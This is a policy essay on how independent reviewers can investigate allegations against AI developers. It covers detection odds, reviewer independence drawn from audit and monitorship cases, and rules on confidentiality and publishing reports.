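In January 2026 they thought that only the first level could be achieved right away. They recommended it as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

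The engineer alleges a hidden system, which second-level audits are not designed to find because the auditor checks a sample of the company's work and assumes the rest is similar. A reviewer with a specific allegation has an advantage, because the screenshots provide dates and perhaps the name of a model, and the reviewer can search everything connected with them. The reviewer would need something like second-level access for a few months, plus the third level's authority to follow the evidence into any system. Otherwise, the company could refuse to open the system in question.

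The levels could also make a reviewer's conclusions easier to interpret. A reviewer could write "We found no evidence of hidden runs" after three weeks of reading company documents or after three months of comparing jobs with logs. A useful report would state, in the same sentence as that finding, which systems and dates the reviewer had checked and what the reviewer had accepted on the company's word.

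### How much a report should change the odds

Suppose the attorney general initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the engineer is right. Suppose also that the reviewer would detect real misuse 60% of the time and wrongly report misuse at an innocent company 5% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this kind of review.

In 1,000 such hypothetical cases, the allegation is true in 200, and the reviewer detects the misuse in 120 of those and misses it in 80. In the other 800, the company is innocent, and the reviewer clears it in 760 and wrongly accuses it in 40. Of the 840 companies that get a clean report, 80, or about 9.5%, are guilty. Of the 160 that get an adverse report, 120, or 75%, are guilty.

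Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answers. If *p* is the initial probability of misuse, *d* the chance of detecting real misuse and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

probability of misuse after a clean report = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

probability of misuse after an adverse report = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For the clean report in the example, this is 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95), or 0.08 / 0.84. The table shows how the results change with the quality of the review when the starting probability is 20%.

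| Chance of detecting real misuse | False-alarm rate | Probability of misuse after a clean report | Probability of misuse after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 60% | 5% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 47.5% | 5% | 12% | 70% |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 25% | 12% | 38% |

Better detection matters most when an inspection finds no misuse. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 95% cuts the probability of misuse remaining after a clean report by a factor of about seven, but makes an adverse report only slightly stronger evidence of misuse.

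A clean report is weaker evidence when access is narrow, because the reviewer cannot detect misuse in systems it cannot inspect. Suppose a reviewer with full access would detect misuse 95% of the time, but the company opens only half of the systems where it could have occurred. If the evidence is equally likely to be in either half, the chance of detection falls to 47.5%, and a clean report leaves a 12% probability of misuse.

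That assumes the company picked the systems without regard to where the evidence was. A guilty company would give the reviewer access only to the half that held no evidence. The reviewer would then be no more likely to report misuse at a guilty company than at an innocent one, and the probability would stay at 20% whatever the reviewer reported. Honest companies can also leave gaps by accident. The first transcripts OpenAI gave METR's investigators were incomplete, and it later supplied a fuller set.

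Missing records can also limit what an inspection establishes. If the company deleted its scheduling logs before a preservation order arrived, the reviewer may find no sign of wrongdoing only because the logs are gone. The reviewer should report that result as inconclusive, because readers could easily mistake a clean report for evidence of innocence.

The reliability of an adverse report depends much more on the false-alarm rate. If the reviewer wrongly accused a quarter of innocent companies, most adverse reports would be wrong. The harmless models that Taylor and colleagues used show how a reviewer who relies on a model's strange behaviour could make this mistake. A reviewer could reduce the risk by asking the company to explain each suspicious record before finishing the report.

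The starting probability also matters. In the original example, where the reviewer detects 60% of real misuse, someone who thought misuse was 50% likely before the clean report would still think it about 30% likely afterward. The engineer's friends and the company's investors could therefore both read the report correctly and still disagree about how likely misuse is.

The chance of detection also varies across the parts of the allegation. A reviewer with good access might find nearly every unlogged run but seldom learn why the executives wanted it. The reviewer's report should give a separate conclusion on each part. Otherwise, strong evidence that the runs took place could make the claim about pressure on officials look better supported than it is.

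A reviewer could replace some of the invented numbers with measured ones. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples in training data to see whether a developer's filters catch them. A trusted engineer could also run 20 harmless jobs outside the normal logging, on dates the reviewer does not know. If the reviewer found 12 of them, 60% would be a reasonable first estimate of the chance of detecting a hidden run. That estimate would probably be too high for a run that executives wanted to hide, because they would take more trouble to conceal it.

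## What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer's independence depends on who chose them, who pays them, who can dismiss them, and what they stand to gain or lose afterwards. A reviewer can be independent in some of these ways but not others. METR took no payment for its review at OpenAI, but OpenAI could decide whether to invite METR back after another accident. The Trump Organization nominated Barbara Jones and paid for her work, but she answered to the judge who had appointed her.

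Reviewers also need to be independent of the accuser. If an attorney general picked and paid the reviewer who investigated the engineer's allegation, the AI developer could fairly ask whether that reviewer would feel free to clear the company.

### Auditors chosen by the factories they inspect

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays a reviewer comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper, since the regulator can disqualify an auditor for an inaccurate report and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

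Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they hadn't taken.

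The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose which of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat would get the new rules.

| | Ordinary audits (240 factories) | Reformed audits (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in 2009; 35,000 to 52,500 in 2010, depending on accuracy |
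| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning |

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories with ordinary audits, whose auditors did not know that this might happen. In 29% of cases, the auditors had falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit.

The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at factories that had not hired it than at those that had. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the whole change.

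Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with reformed audits, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The way the regulator enforced its limits probably explains this pattern. It seldom closed a factory for slightly exceeding a limit, but when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's power. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest auditor. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also increased the estimated fall in pollution, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped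 the highest 1% of readings.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in 2010, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the reforms depended on one another. A factory can bribe even an auditor it did not choose if nobody checks the readings, and auditors still gain business from a reputation for leniency if factories choose them.

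### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI developers

The researchers think auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth wherever the inspected company hires them. But they caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and that the improvement might fade after two years if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

Some of the reforms would suit an AI developer. An authority could draw a reviewer at random from a list of qualified people and pay the reviewer from a fund that all developers pay into. A second reviewer could repeat part of the analysis on a sealed copy of the scheduling records.

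Other parts of a review would be harder to repeat. A college could take another water sample within a couple of weeks and compare the two readings, but a second reviewer would be interviewing executives who had already heard the questions. It would also be hard to pay reviewers for accuracy about why the executives ran a model, because nobody would have the right answer to check theirs against.

There would also be far fewer reviewers to choose from than in Gujarat's experiment, which drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. If only five groups could inspect an AI developer and three had recently worked for it, choosing one at random would do little to ensure independence.

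An interim reviewer also usually does a single job for a company, whereas a factory's auditor hopes to be hired again next year. The interim reviewer therefore has less incentive to please the company, unless they want work from other developers that might prefer someone lenient.

### Apple's dispute with its monitor

Apple could neither choose nor dismiss Michael Bromwich, the lawyer who monitored it after it lost an antitrust case. That made him independent of Apple, but Apple complained that he was too close to its opponents.

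In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had helped five publishers conspire to raise the price of e-books. She ordered the company to adopt antitrust policies and training, which a monitor would evaluate. The Justice Department and the states that had sued Apple nominated the monitor. Apple could object to the plaintiffs' candidates but could not propose its own without their agreement, and it had to pay the monitor on terms the plaintiffs approved. Cote appointed Bromwich that October for a two-year term, Publishers Weekly reported.

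According to the opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Apple Inc.* (2015), Cote ordered Bromwich to assess Apple's policies as of 90 days after his appointment, but within six days Bromwich asked to interview directors. He said his private conversations with Cote had led him to think he should start fast. When Apple's lawyers resisted, he wrote to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and the board, and urged them to deal with him directly.

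Bromwich's earlier monitorships had all followed settlements, and he said none of those companies had hired outside lawyers to deal with him. Apple had lost a trial and was appealing. An AI developer that denied the engineer's allegation would probably be at least as guarded as Apple was.

Apple and Bromwich also fought over fees. Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15% administrative fee, and $1,025 an hour for a second lawyer who, unlike him, knew antitrust law. He billed $138,432 within two weeks of his appointment. When Apple called the rate unreasonable, he replied that he set his fees with the plaintiffs' approval and that Apple had no say. After mediation, his rate fell to $1,000 an hour.

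In December Apple asked Cote to suspend her order. Bromwich wrote a statement criticising Apple's behaviour, and the plaintiffs filed it with their own arguments. Apple then asked Cote to disqualify him for bias, and she refused.

The appeals court upheld her decision in May 2015, but with reservations. Judge Dennis Jacobs called it "remarkable" that an arm of the court would take one party's side in a dispute before that court. He described the fee arrangement as "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances", because Apple's opponents had nominated Bromwich and negotiated his pay.

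None of this was enough to remove Bromwich. The only evidence of improper contact with the plaintiffs was one filing, and the appeals court could overrule Cote only if she had abused her discretion. Apple would also have had to pay any replacement. The court left Apple free to seek his removal again with new evidence. An earlier panel had limited Bromwich to evaluating the compliance programme, so he could not investigate whether employees were obeying the law.

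Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the result but put much of the blame on Apple. Cote had set up a procedure for the company to take a complaint to the plaintiffs within ten days and then to her. Apple mostly let its complaints accumulate. For example, it waited nearly two months to complain to her about the monitor's hourly rate. When Apple asked whether employees could have lawyers at interviews, Cote promptly confirmed that they could.

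The attorney general in the engineer's case should therefore avoid negotiating the reviewer's pay. A judge or another neutral body could choose the reviewer, approve the fees and settle complaints within days.

The method of payment also matters. An hourly rate rewards a reviewer for taking longer, while a flat fee rewards doing as little as possible. The repeated readings in Gujarat guarded against reviewers doing too little, but the researchers could also estimate the cost of an audit in advance. Nobody could estimate in advance what a search for hidden model runs would cost, so a neutral body would have to approve the budget in stages.

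Letting the authority dismiss a reviewer can also weaken the reviewer's independence. In 2025, the Justice Department ended Glencore's monitorships early as its enforcement priorities changed. If an attorney general could dismiss a reviewer at will, the reviewer might worry about displeasing the next attorney general. Requiring a judge's approval and a stated reason for dismissal would be safer.

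### The law firm that OpenAI's board hired

OpenAI's own board controlled nearly everything about the review of the company by the law firm WilmerHale. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Four days later, OpenAI decided to rehire them. On 8 December, a special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale to examine what had happened.

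WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, according to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. The firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board endorsed his return as chief executive and gave him back his board seat.

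Not all of the conclusions favoured Altman. WilmerHale found, for example, that the old board's public explanation of its decision was accurate. But the new board was reviewing a decision it had strong reasons to support. If the firm had concluded that Altman had to leave, OpenAI could have faced the same crisis again.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's findings. That became more of a problem in April 2026, when the New Yorker described memos by OpenAI staff that its reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). WilmerHale may well have considered the same memos, since it evaluated management concerns raised with the old board, but outsiders cannot tell from the summary how much weight the firm gave them.

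A board can get useful advice from a law firm it trusts, and can hire one much faster than a court can appoint a monitor. In the engineer's case, an honest board could have the firm preserve the scheduling records the day it heard the allegation. But the firm's client would be the company, which could dismiss the firm and would normally decide what to publish. An attorney general would therefore have good reason to want someone else to check a report that cleared the company.

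### Rules on later work at Google's competitors

A reviewer may also go easy on a company in the hope of a job there. Google's search committee has unusually broad rules against this. Its members and staff may not work for Google or any competitor during their service or for a year afterwards, unless the court approves. The ban on working for competitors is meant to stop reviewers from being too harsh on Google to please a rival, or from taking its secrets to one.

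The judgment defines a competitor as any company that offers a general search engine, search text advertisements or a generative AI product in the United States, or that might start to. This could cover much of the technology industry, and the committee's members asked for a clearer rule. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the two sides proposed to the court in August 2026 a list of companies that would definitely count: Anthropic, Brave, DeepSeek, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity, Yahoo and SpaceXAI. Companies that have qualified for help under the judgment, or have applied to, would also count.

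Someone leaving the committee could still ask to join a listed company, but would have to justify the exception if either side objected. To join any other company that fit the definition, they would have to give notice and state that, to their knowledge, the work would not support search, search advertising or generative AI products. Google and the plaintiffs would then have five business days to object, and whoever objected would have to prove that the company was a competitor.

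How reviewers are paid and legally protected also affects their independence. The committee hires its staff through its own company, Remedies Technical Committee, Inc., so they do not depend on Google for their jobs in the way that the engineers at Huawei's evaluation centre depended on Huawei. Microsoft paid for its earlier committee, which shows that a company can fund reviewers it does not employ.

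The two sides were still negotiating how Google would indemnify the committee's members and staff, that is, cover their costs if someone sued them over their work. They received the committee's proposal on 13 August and, because it was complex, asked for two weeks to discuss it. An engineer who could lose personal assets in a lawsuit might hesitate to write an adverse report, so an interim reviewer would need this protection before starting.

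### The cost of strict rules when experts are scarce

Most of the researchers who can evaluate the most advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). Nearly 70% of new AI PhD graduates go straight into the private sector. Even METR, a nonprofit, receives free computing credits from companies whose models it evaluates.

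A ban like the one on Google's committee would keep a reviewer out of many of the best-paid jobs in the field for a year. A lawyer who serves as a compliance monitor gives up much less, because the Justice Department's rules bar a monitor from working for the monitored company for a few years afterwards but allow the monitor to join a competitor immediately.

Strict rules might therefore leave mostly academics, retired engineers and people who never wanted to work at an AI company. Some of them would be excellent reviewers, but few would have recent experience of how a developer schedules computing jobs or logs prompts, the knowledge most needed to review the engineer's allegation. Rules against past ties could exclude still more people, especially if they covered anyone who owned shares in a former employer.

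One solution would be to pay reviewers during the year in which they cannot take certain jobs. The ban could also be narrower for a short review, since someone who spent six weeks comparing job records with logs would learn less of commercial value than someone who spent years studying Google's search algorithms. A reviewer could disclose minor conflicts and leave the affected work to a colleague. But nobody should inspect a company while negotiating for a job there, even if few other people have the skills to do the review.

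### Whether AI developers should choose their own verifiers

In 2026, American lawmakers considered using private organisations to check AI developers, and a public dispute arose over who should choose and pay them. Under the leading proposals, the government would set safety goals and license several independent verification organisations. Developers would then typically choose one and pay it, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors.

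Supporters think private experts would do the job better than a government agency. Ball argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposed that competing private bodies try out different standards and methods under government supervision. Developers that opted in would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach.

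Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that developers cannot be trusted to assess their own work. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) makes the same point by citing Boeing, which does not decide alone whether a new aircraft is ready to fly.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil agrees that private experts could do better than a government agency, but objects to letting developers choose them. He compares the plan to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities could shop around for a favourable rating, which put pressure on the rating agencies to be lenient. Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil answers that officials would need great technical skill to notice the leniency, and that private verifiers were proposed because governments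 lack this skill.

He would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would have reason to judge the danger accurately, because they would have to pay the claims if they underestimated it and would lose customers to cheaper rivals if they overestimated it. They could hire the same technical experts and demand safety improvements as a condition of coverage. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, is a precedent. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed to understand the risks of electricity.

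Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their own products. Weil thinks this works because faulty products usually injure the people who buy them, so buyers want honest tests. An AI system can harm people who never bought it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who founded an institute to promote AI audits, told Fortune (2026) that business customers might demand audits before buying a model. They have less reason to do so when the harm falls on others, and no customer could demand an audit of the unreleased model in the engineer's case.

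The Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a fellow, has published the opposing view that insurers probably cannot accurately model many of the most important AI risks or get developers to reduce them. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. They would need a good technical reviewer before they could set a sensible price.

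Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses, and that insurers could charge more when a developer's systems were hard to evaluate. He concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme catastrophes, because no insurer could pay for one. He wants continued public oversight for those catastrophes, and suggests making all leading developers share the cost if any one of them causes one.

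The Gujarat experiment suggests a simpler change. The auditors there remained private, but they became much more honest when the factories no longer chose or paid them and engineering colleges, rather than the regulator, repeated some of their readings. A law on AI verifiers could similarly assign them to developers and pay a second group to check a sample of their work. This would remove some of the competition that Ball wants, although verifiers could still compete to get onto the list.

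An insurer would be particularly unsuited to reviewing the engineer's allegation. Liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder caused deliberately, so the insurer might owe nothing if the executives had used the model to pressure officials. It would then have little reason to look for such misuse in advance. If an official sued the company, the insurer might even save money by concluding that the executives had acted on purpose.

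## What stays secret, and when to publish

A secret report may convince nobody, even if the reviewer is independent. But publishing a report on an AI developer could help its rivals, expose employees who spoke to the reviewer, or damage a company that did nothing wrong, so the reviewer has to keep different information from different people.

| Information | Who should not see it | Possible harm | Who may still need it |
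|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Rivals and the public | A rival copies expensive research | The reviewer |
| Model weights | Anyone outside the company | A thief runs the model without its safeguards | The reviewer, on the company's own machines |
| Security weaknesses | The public, until the company fixes them | Attackers exploit them | The company |
| Names of the accuser and of staff who help the reviewer | The company's managers and the public | Retaliation | The reviewer, and sometimes a judge |
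| Customers' conversations and the company's legal advice | The government | Officials learn things that they would normally need a warrant to see, or that the law keeps private | The reviewer, if they bear on the allegation |
| The allegation itself, before any finding | The public | Customers leave an innocent company | The authority and the company |

One report could contain all of this. If an employee points out a security flaw, for example, the reviewer should tell the company about the flaw but not name the employee.

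### Candour, security and fairness

People usually tell a reviewer more if they expect privacy. HSBC's monitor, Michael Cherkasky, said in a sworn court statement that he had relied on candid help from the bank's employees. Foreign regulators had let him see confidential client information because they presumed it would stay that way, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026). The Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ D.C. Circuit* (2026) predicts that if reports like his became public, banks and their examiners would avoid difficult conversations and put less in writing.

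Secrecy can also protect security. A detailed account of a bank's weak controls might help money launderers, and a list of an AI developer's unlogged systems would help an employee who wanted to hide a run.

Fairness matters most in an interim review, because the company, unlike HSBC, has admitted nothing.

### The HSBC monitor's report

Cherkasky's report of January 2015 ran to more than 1,000 pages. John Gleeson, the judge handling the suspended charges against HSBC, ordered the government to file it with the court and at first kept it sealed. In November 2015 Hubert Dean Moore Jr., who had complained about HSBC to a consumer regulator, wrote to Gleeson that the report might be relevant to his complaint. Gleeson treated the letter as a request to unseal the report. In January 2016 he agreed to release most of it but withheld employees' identities, details that criminals could use, and five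 of the six appendices on particular countries.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed Gleeson in July 2017 without deciding whether his redactions were good enough. The public has a presumptive right to see documents that help a court do its work. But Chief Judge Katzmann wrote in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017) that Gleeson had no authority to supervise the agreement without some sign of impropriety, because the Constitution leaves prosecution to the executive branch. The report was therefore not a court document, even though it was in the court's files.

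The same court had earlier recognised the public's right to see reports on corruption in a union and on conditions in two county jails, because those settlements gave a judge a continuing role. So the HSBC decision depended on who supervised the settlement rather than on how sensitive the report was. Judge Pooler, who agreed with the result, called on Congress to give judges explicit power over deferred prosecution agreements, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report*.

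Katzmann pointed out that people could still ask for the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. BuzzFeed and its reporter Jason Leopold did so in 2019, and sued when the Justice Department refused. Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled for the department, but an appeals court in Washington sent the case back to him and required the department to show that releasing each part of the report would do foreseeable harm (Rogers 2024).

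Contreras, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, then read the redacted report privately. On 15 January 2026 he ruled that all of it could stay secret, though he rejected several of the department's arguments. He thought a few more redactions would deal with the danger from criminals. HSBC had worried, for instance, about criticism of software whose name Gleeson had already removed. The department also had not explained why weaknesses from 2015 would still damage confidence in the bank a decade later.

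He found the argument about candour more convincing. He doubted that a bank facing prosecution would become much less cooperative, but thought its employees might become more guarded even if the report did not name them. That risk justified withholding the monitor's criticisms of the bank, but not routine passages about the monitor's methods.

Only the argument about foreign regulators applied to every page. Britain's FCA said under oath that it had expected the whole report to stay confidential and might stop sharing information with American regulators if American courts could release it. Contreras concluded that publishing even a harmless passage could make foreign regulators less willing to help future monitors. BuzzFeed and Leopold appealed, and as of the end of July 2026 the appeals court had not scheduled a hearing.

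The argument about foreign regulators would be weak in the engineer's case if all the evidence was in the United States. It also depended on what those regulators expected. If Cherkasky had told them at the start that he would publish part of his report, publication would not have surprised them, although they might have shared less with him. They apparently tolerated the public summaries that the Justice Department filed every quarter, including the April 2015 summary about HSBC's managers and internal auditors. Contreras saw no conflict, because the summaries did not reproduce the monitor's text.

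### The Siemens records

Contreras had already dealt with exaggerated claims of secrecy in a case about Siemens, the German engineering company. Siemens pleaded guilty in 2008 to violating the accounting rules in America's foreign bribery law. Its monitor, Theo Waigel, made more than 150 recommendations over four years. In 2013 the nonprofit news organisation 100Reporters asked the Justice Department for his work plans, reports and related records, and it sued a year later. The department released about 500 pages, many with redactions, and withheld another 4,293 entirely.

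Siemens and Waigel joined the lawsuit to oppose further disclosure. Courthouse News reported that Waigel had promised Siemens confidentiality and feared that disclosure would harm his reputation and future monitors' access to companies.

The department and Siemens said the work plans were full of sensitive business information, such as contracts and bids. Contreras (2018), in *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice*, checked this by reading the plan and report for the third year. The plan mostly described what Waigel's team had done, such as reviewing about 10,000 documents, and what it would do next. Contreras found that the plan contained very few details about the business.

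The Justice Department's *100Reporters LLC v. DOJ* summarises how Judge Contreras divided the records. Officials could withhold the annual reports as part of their deliberations, partly because companies might disclose less if such reports became public. They could not withhold the final work plans as deliberative records. Contreras protected the names of ordinary employees, who might face retaliation from their bosses, but not the names of Waigel's team, because knowing the team's seniority and experience would help the public see how seriously the department took its oversight of Siemens.

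DWT, the law firm that represented 100Reporters, called the ruling a victory (DWT 2018), but it had taken four years. A reviewer at an AI developer could avoid much of this kind of dispute by describing methods and company secrets in separate documents from the start.

### The leaked report on RBS

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) case was closer to an interim review because it started with an allegation. In November 2013 Lawrence Tomlinson published a report accusing the bank of mistreating small businesses in its Global Restructuring Group, a unit for customers in financial trouble. Two months later the Financial Conduct Authority appointed the consultancy Promontory as skilled person. According to Greig-Smith (2017), the unit had handled more than 12,000 businesses, and critics alleged that it had pushed viable ones into distress.

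Promontory finished its report in September 2016. According to Board Agenda, the report found "widespread inappropriate treatment" that had probably caused material financial distress at about one in six of the businesses it sampled. The FCA published an interim summary but not the full report, which leaked.

In February 2018 Nicky Morgan, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, gave the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) a week to publish the report on RBS's Global Restructuring Group or hand it over. According to City AM's *Nicky Morgan demands FCA publish RBS-GRG report by next week*, she called the regulator's progress unreasonably slow. The FCA replied in *RBS Global Restructuring Group (GRG)* (2018) that there were legal obstacles. UK law generally stops the regulator from disclosing confidential information without the consent of both the people who supplied it and those it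 concerns.

Someone put a version of the 361-page report online on 12 February. Four days later the FCA, which still lacked the consents it needed, sent the report to the Treasury Committee (Chen, 2018, *FCA sends RBS report to committee but declines to publish*). The committee published it unredacted on 20 February (Treasury Committee, 2018). It acknowledged that such reports are usually confidential but cited an "overwhelming public interest" (Financial Reporter, *Treasury Committee publishes full FCA report into RBS*).

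Secrecy did little to protect RBS's reputation, because the allegations were public before the review began. It also meant that nobody controlled the eventual disclosure. If the FCA had arranged the consents and a publication date in 2014, it could have removed sensitive details and still told customers the result much earlier.

The publication does not seem to have ruined the skilled-person system, since the FCA still commissions dozens of reviews a year. That is only weak evidence against the worry that publication makes people less candid, because firms cannot refuse a review and nobody has measured whether their employees now tell reviewers less.

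### Why the public needs to see the work

If a report stays secret, the public has to trust both the reviewer and the officials who act on the report. Prosecutors dropped the charges against HSBC less than three years after its monitor criticised the bank's slow progress. Without the monitor's reports, outsiders cannot judge whether HSBC had improved enough to justify dropping the charges.

A judge who reads a report privately can provide some reassurance. Contreras wrote that he had seen no hint that the Justice Department was hiding embarrassing failures by regulators. But he was deciding whether the law required disclosure, not whether Cherkasky had tested the bank's controls properly.

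Publishing a reviewer's report lets other experts look for mistakes in the review. The FTX examiner's public report showed how heavily he had relied on the company's lawyers. An engineer reading a report on an AI developer might notice that the reviewer had compared prompt logs with one computing cluster but not with another that could run the same model. The reviewer could then check the second cluster, if its records still existed.

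The public also has an interest in how officials choose reviewers. Judge Contreras ordered the Justice Department to release the names of people nominated as monitors in foreign bribery cases, and records of the selection process, in a lawsuit by the journalist Dylan Tokar, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Publishing a reviewer's name, fees and past ties to the company would not reveal technical secrets.

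### What the company may see

A company cannot answer a report properly without knowing the evidence behind it. But witnesses may refuse to help a reviewer if the company can read everything they say.

Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had to balance these interests in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, an order of 29 May 2026. Google's technical committee relies partly on confidential information from other companies. Google wanted some of its lawyers to see all the third-party material the committee had "considered", automatically with each recommendation. The plaintiffs proposed showing them only what the committee had "relied upon" for the important parts of each recommendation, without duplicates.

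Mehta chose the plaintiffs' version because he feared that giving Google wider access would deter other companies from speaking freely. Google objected that the narrower test was subjective and denied it due process. Mehta replied that Google could request more material and bring its objections to him. Google had also cited no authority for giving a defendant the same access to evidence after judgment as before trial.

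Competitors' business plans, which some must submit to qualify for help under the judgment, get extra protection. Google may see the parts the committee relied on only if it believes in good faith that it needs them to assess the recommendation. But if Google asks to show a company's confidential information to more people and that company does not reply, Google may do so.

An AI developer under interim review would have a stronger claim than Google to see the reviewer's evidence, because no court has ruled against it. Evidence that the reviewer set aside might clear the company. Suppose a cloud provider says that the machines in the engineer's screenshot were switched off that day, and the reviewer decides that the provider has confused two dates. If the report relies only on other records, the company might never learn of the provider's statement under a rule like Mehta's.

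Before the reviewer makes a finding, the company should therefore see the evidence the reviewer relied on and any significant evidence against the finding. US prosecutors have a similar duty to give criminal defendants evidence that favours the defence. The reviewer could disclose the material once the logs have been safely copied.

Witnesses' names can usually stay out of this disclosure. A reviewer can tell the company that an employee described an unlogged cluster, then rely on the cluster's records. But if the attorney general later sues and the case depends on that employee's account, the company can normally learn the employee's name and question them. The reviewer should explain this before the interview instead of promising complete anonymity.

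### Whether employees will talk

Confidentiality does little to help employees who do not know what they may tell a reviewer. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its review of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company, which gave few details, called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

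The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them.

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and understood that senior colleagues supported the work. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove that access, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's model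 designs to the press.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company has good reason to enforce its confidentiality rules, and an employee could break a sensible one while talking to an approved reviewer. Even so, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious, since they know that METR's contact lost his job but may not know exactly why. Korbak and colleagues, who are parties to the dispute and not neutral witnesses, said their former coworkers were already afraid to speak.

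They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Twenty House Democrats also asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

An order for an interim review could state in advance that employees may answer any question within the review's scope and give the reviewer any relevant record through a secure channel. The reviewer would then be responsible for keeping the material confidential. The order could also require the company, before dismissing anyone who had helped, to show a neutral person that it had an unrelated reason. Employees would still have to follow the ordinary rules about speaking to journalists or competitors.

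### Workable rules for publication

The order or agreement that starts a review should set a publication date, perhaps 60 days after the reviewer finishes. A judge could postpone publication for a stated period, for example while the company repairs a security flaw or prosecutors secure evidence. The parties should get any consents they need at the start, and tell foreign regulators and other sources what will become public.

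Fairness requires an exception when the allegation is still private. If the reviewer finds no evidence for it, a public report naming the company would create the suspicion that the secrecy was meant to prevent. The authority could instead count the review in an annual total and publish a summary that doesn't name the company. If rumours spread, the company could ask for a report that names it. If the allegation is already public, the authority should publish the summary on the fixed date, even if the result is inconclusive.

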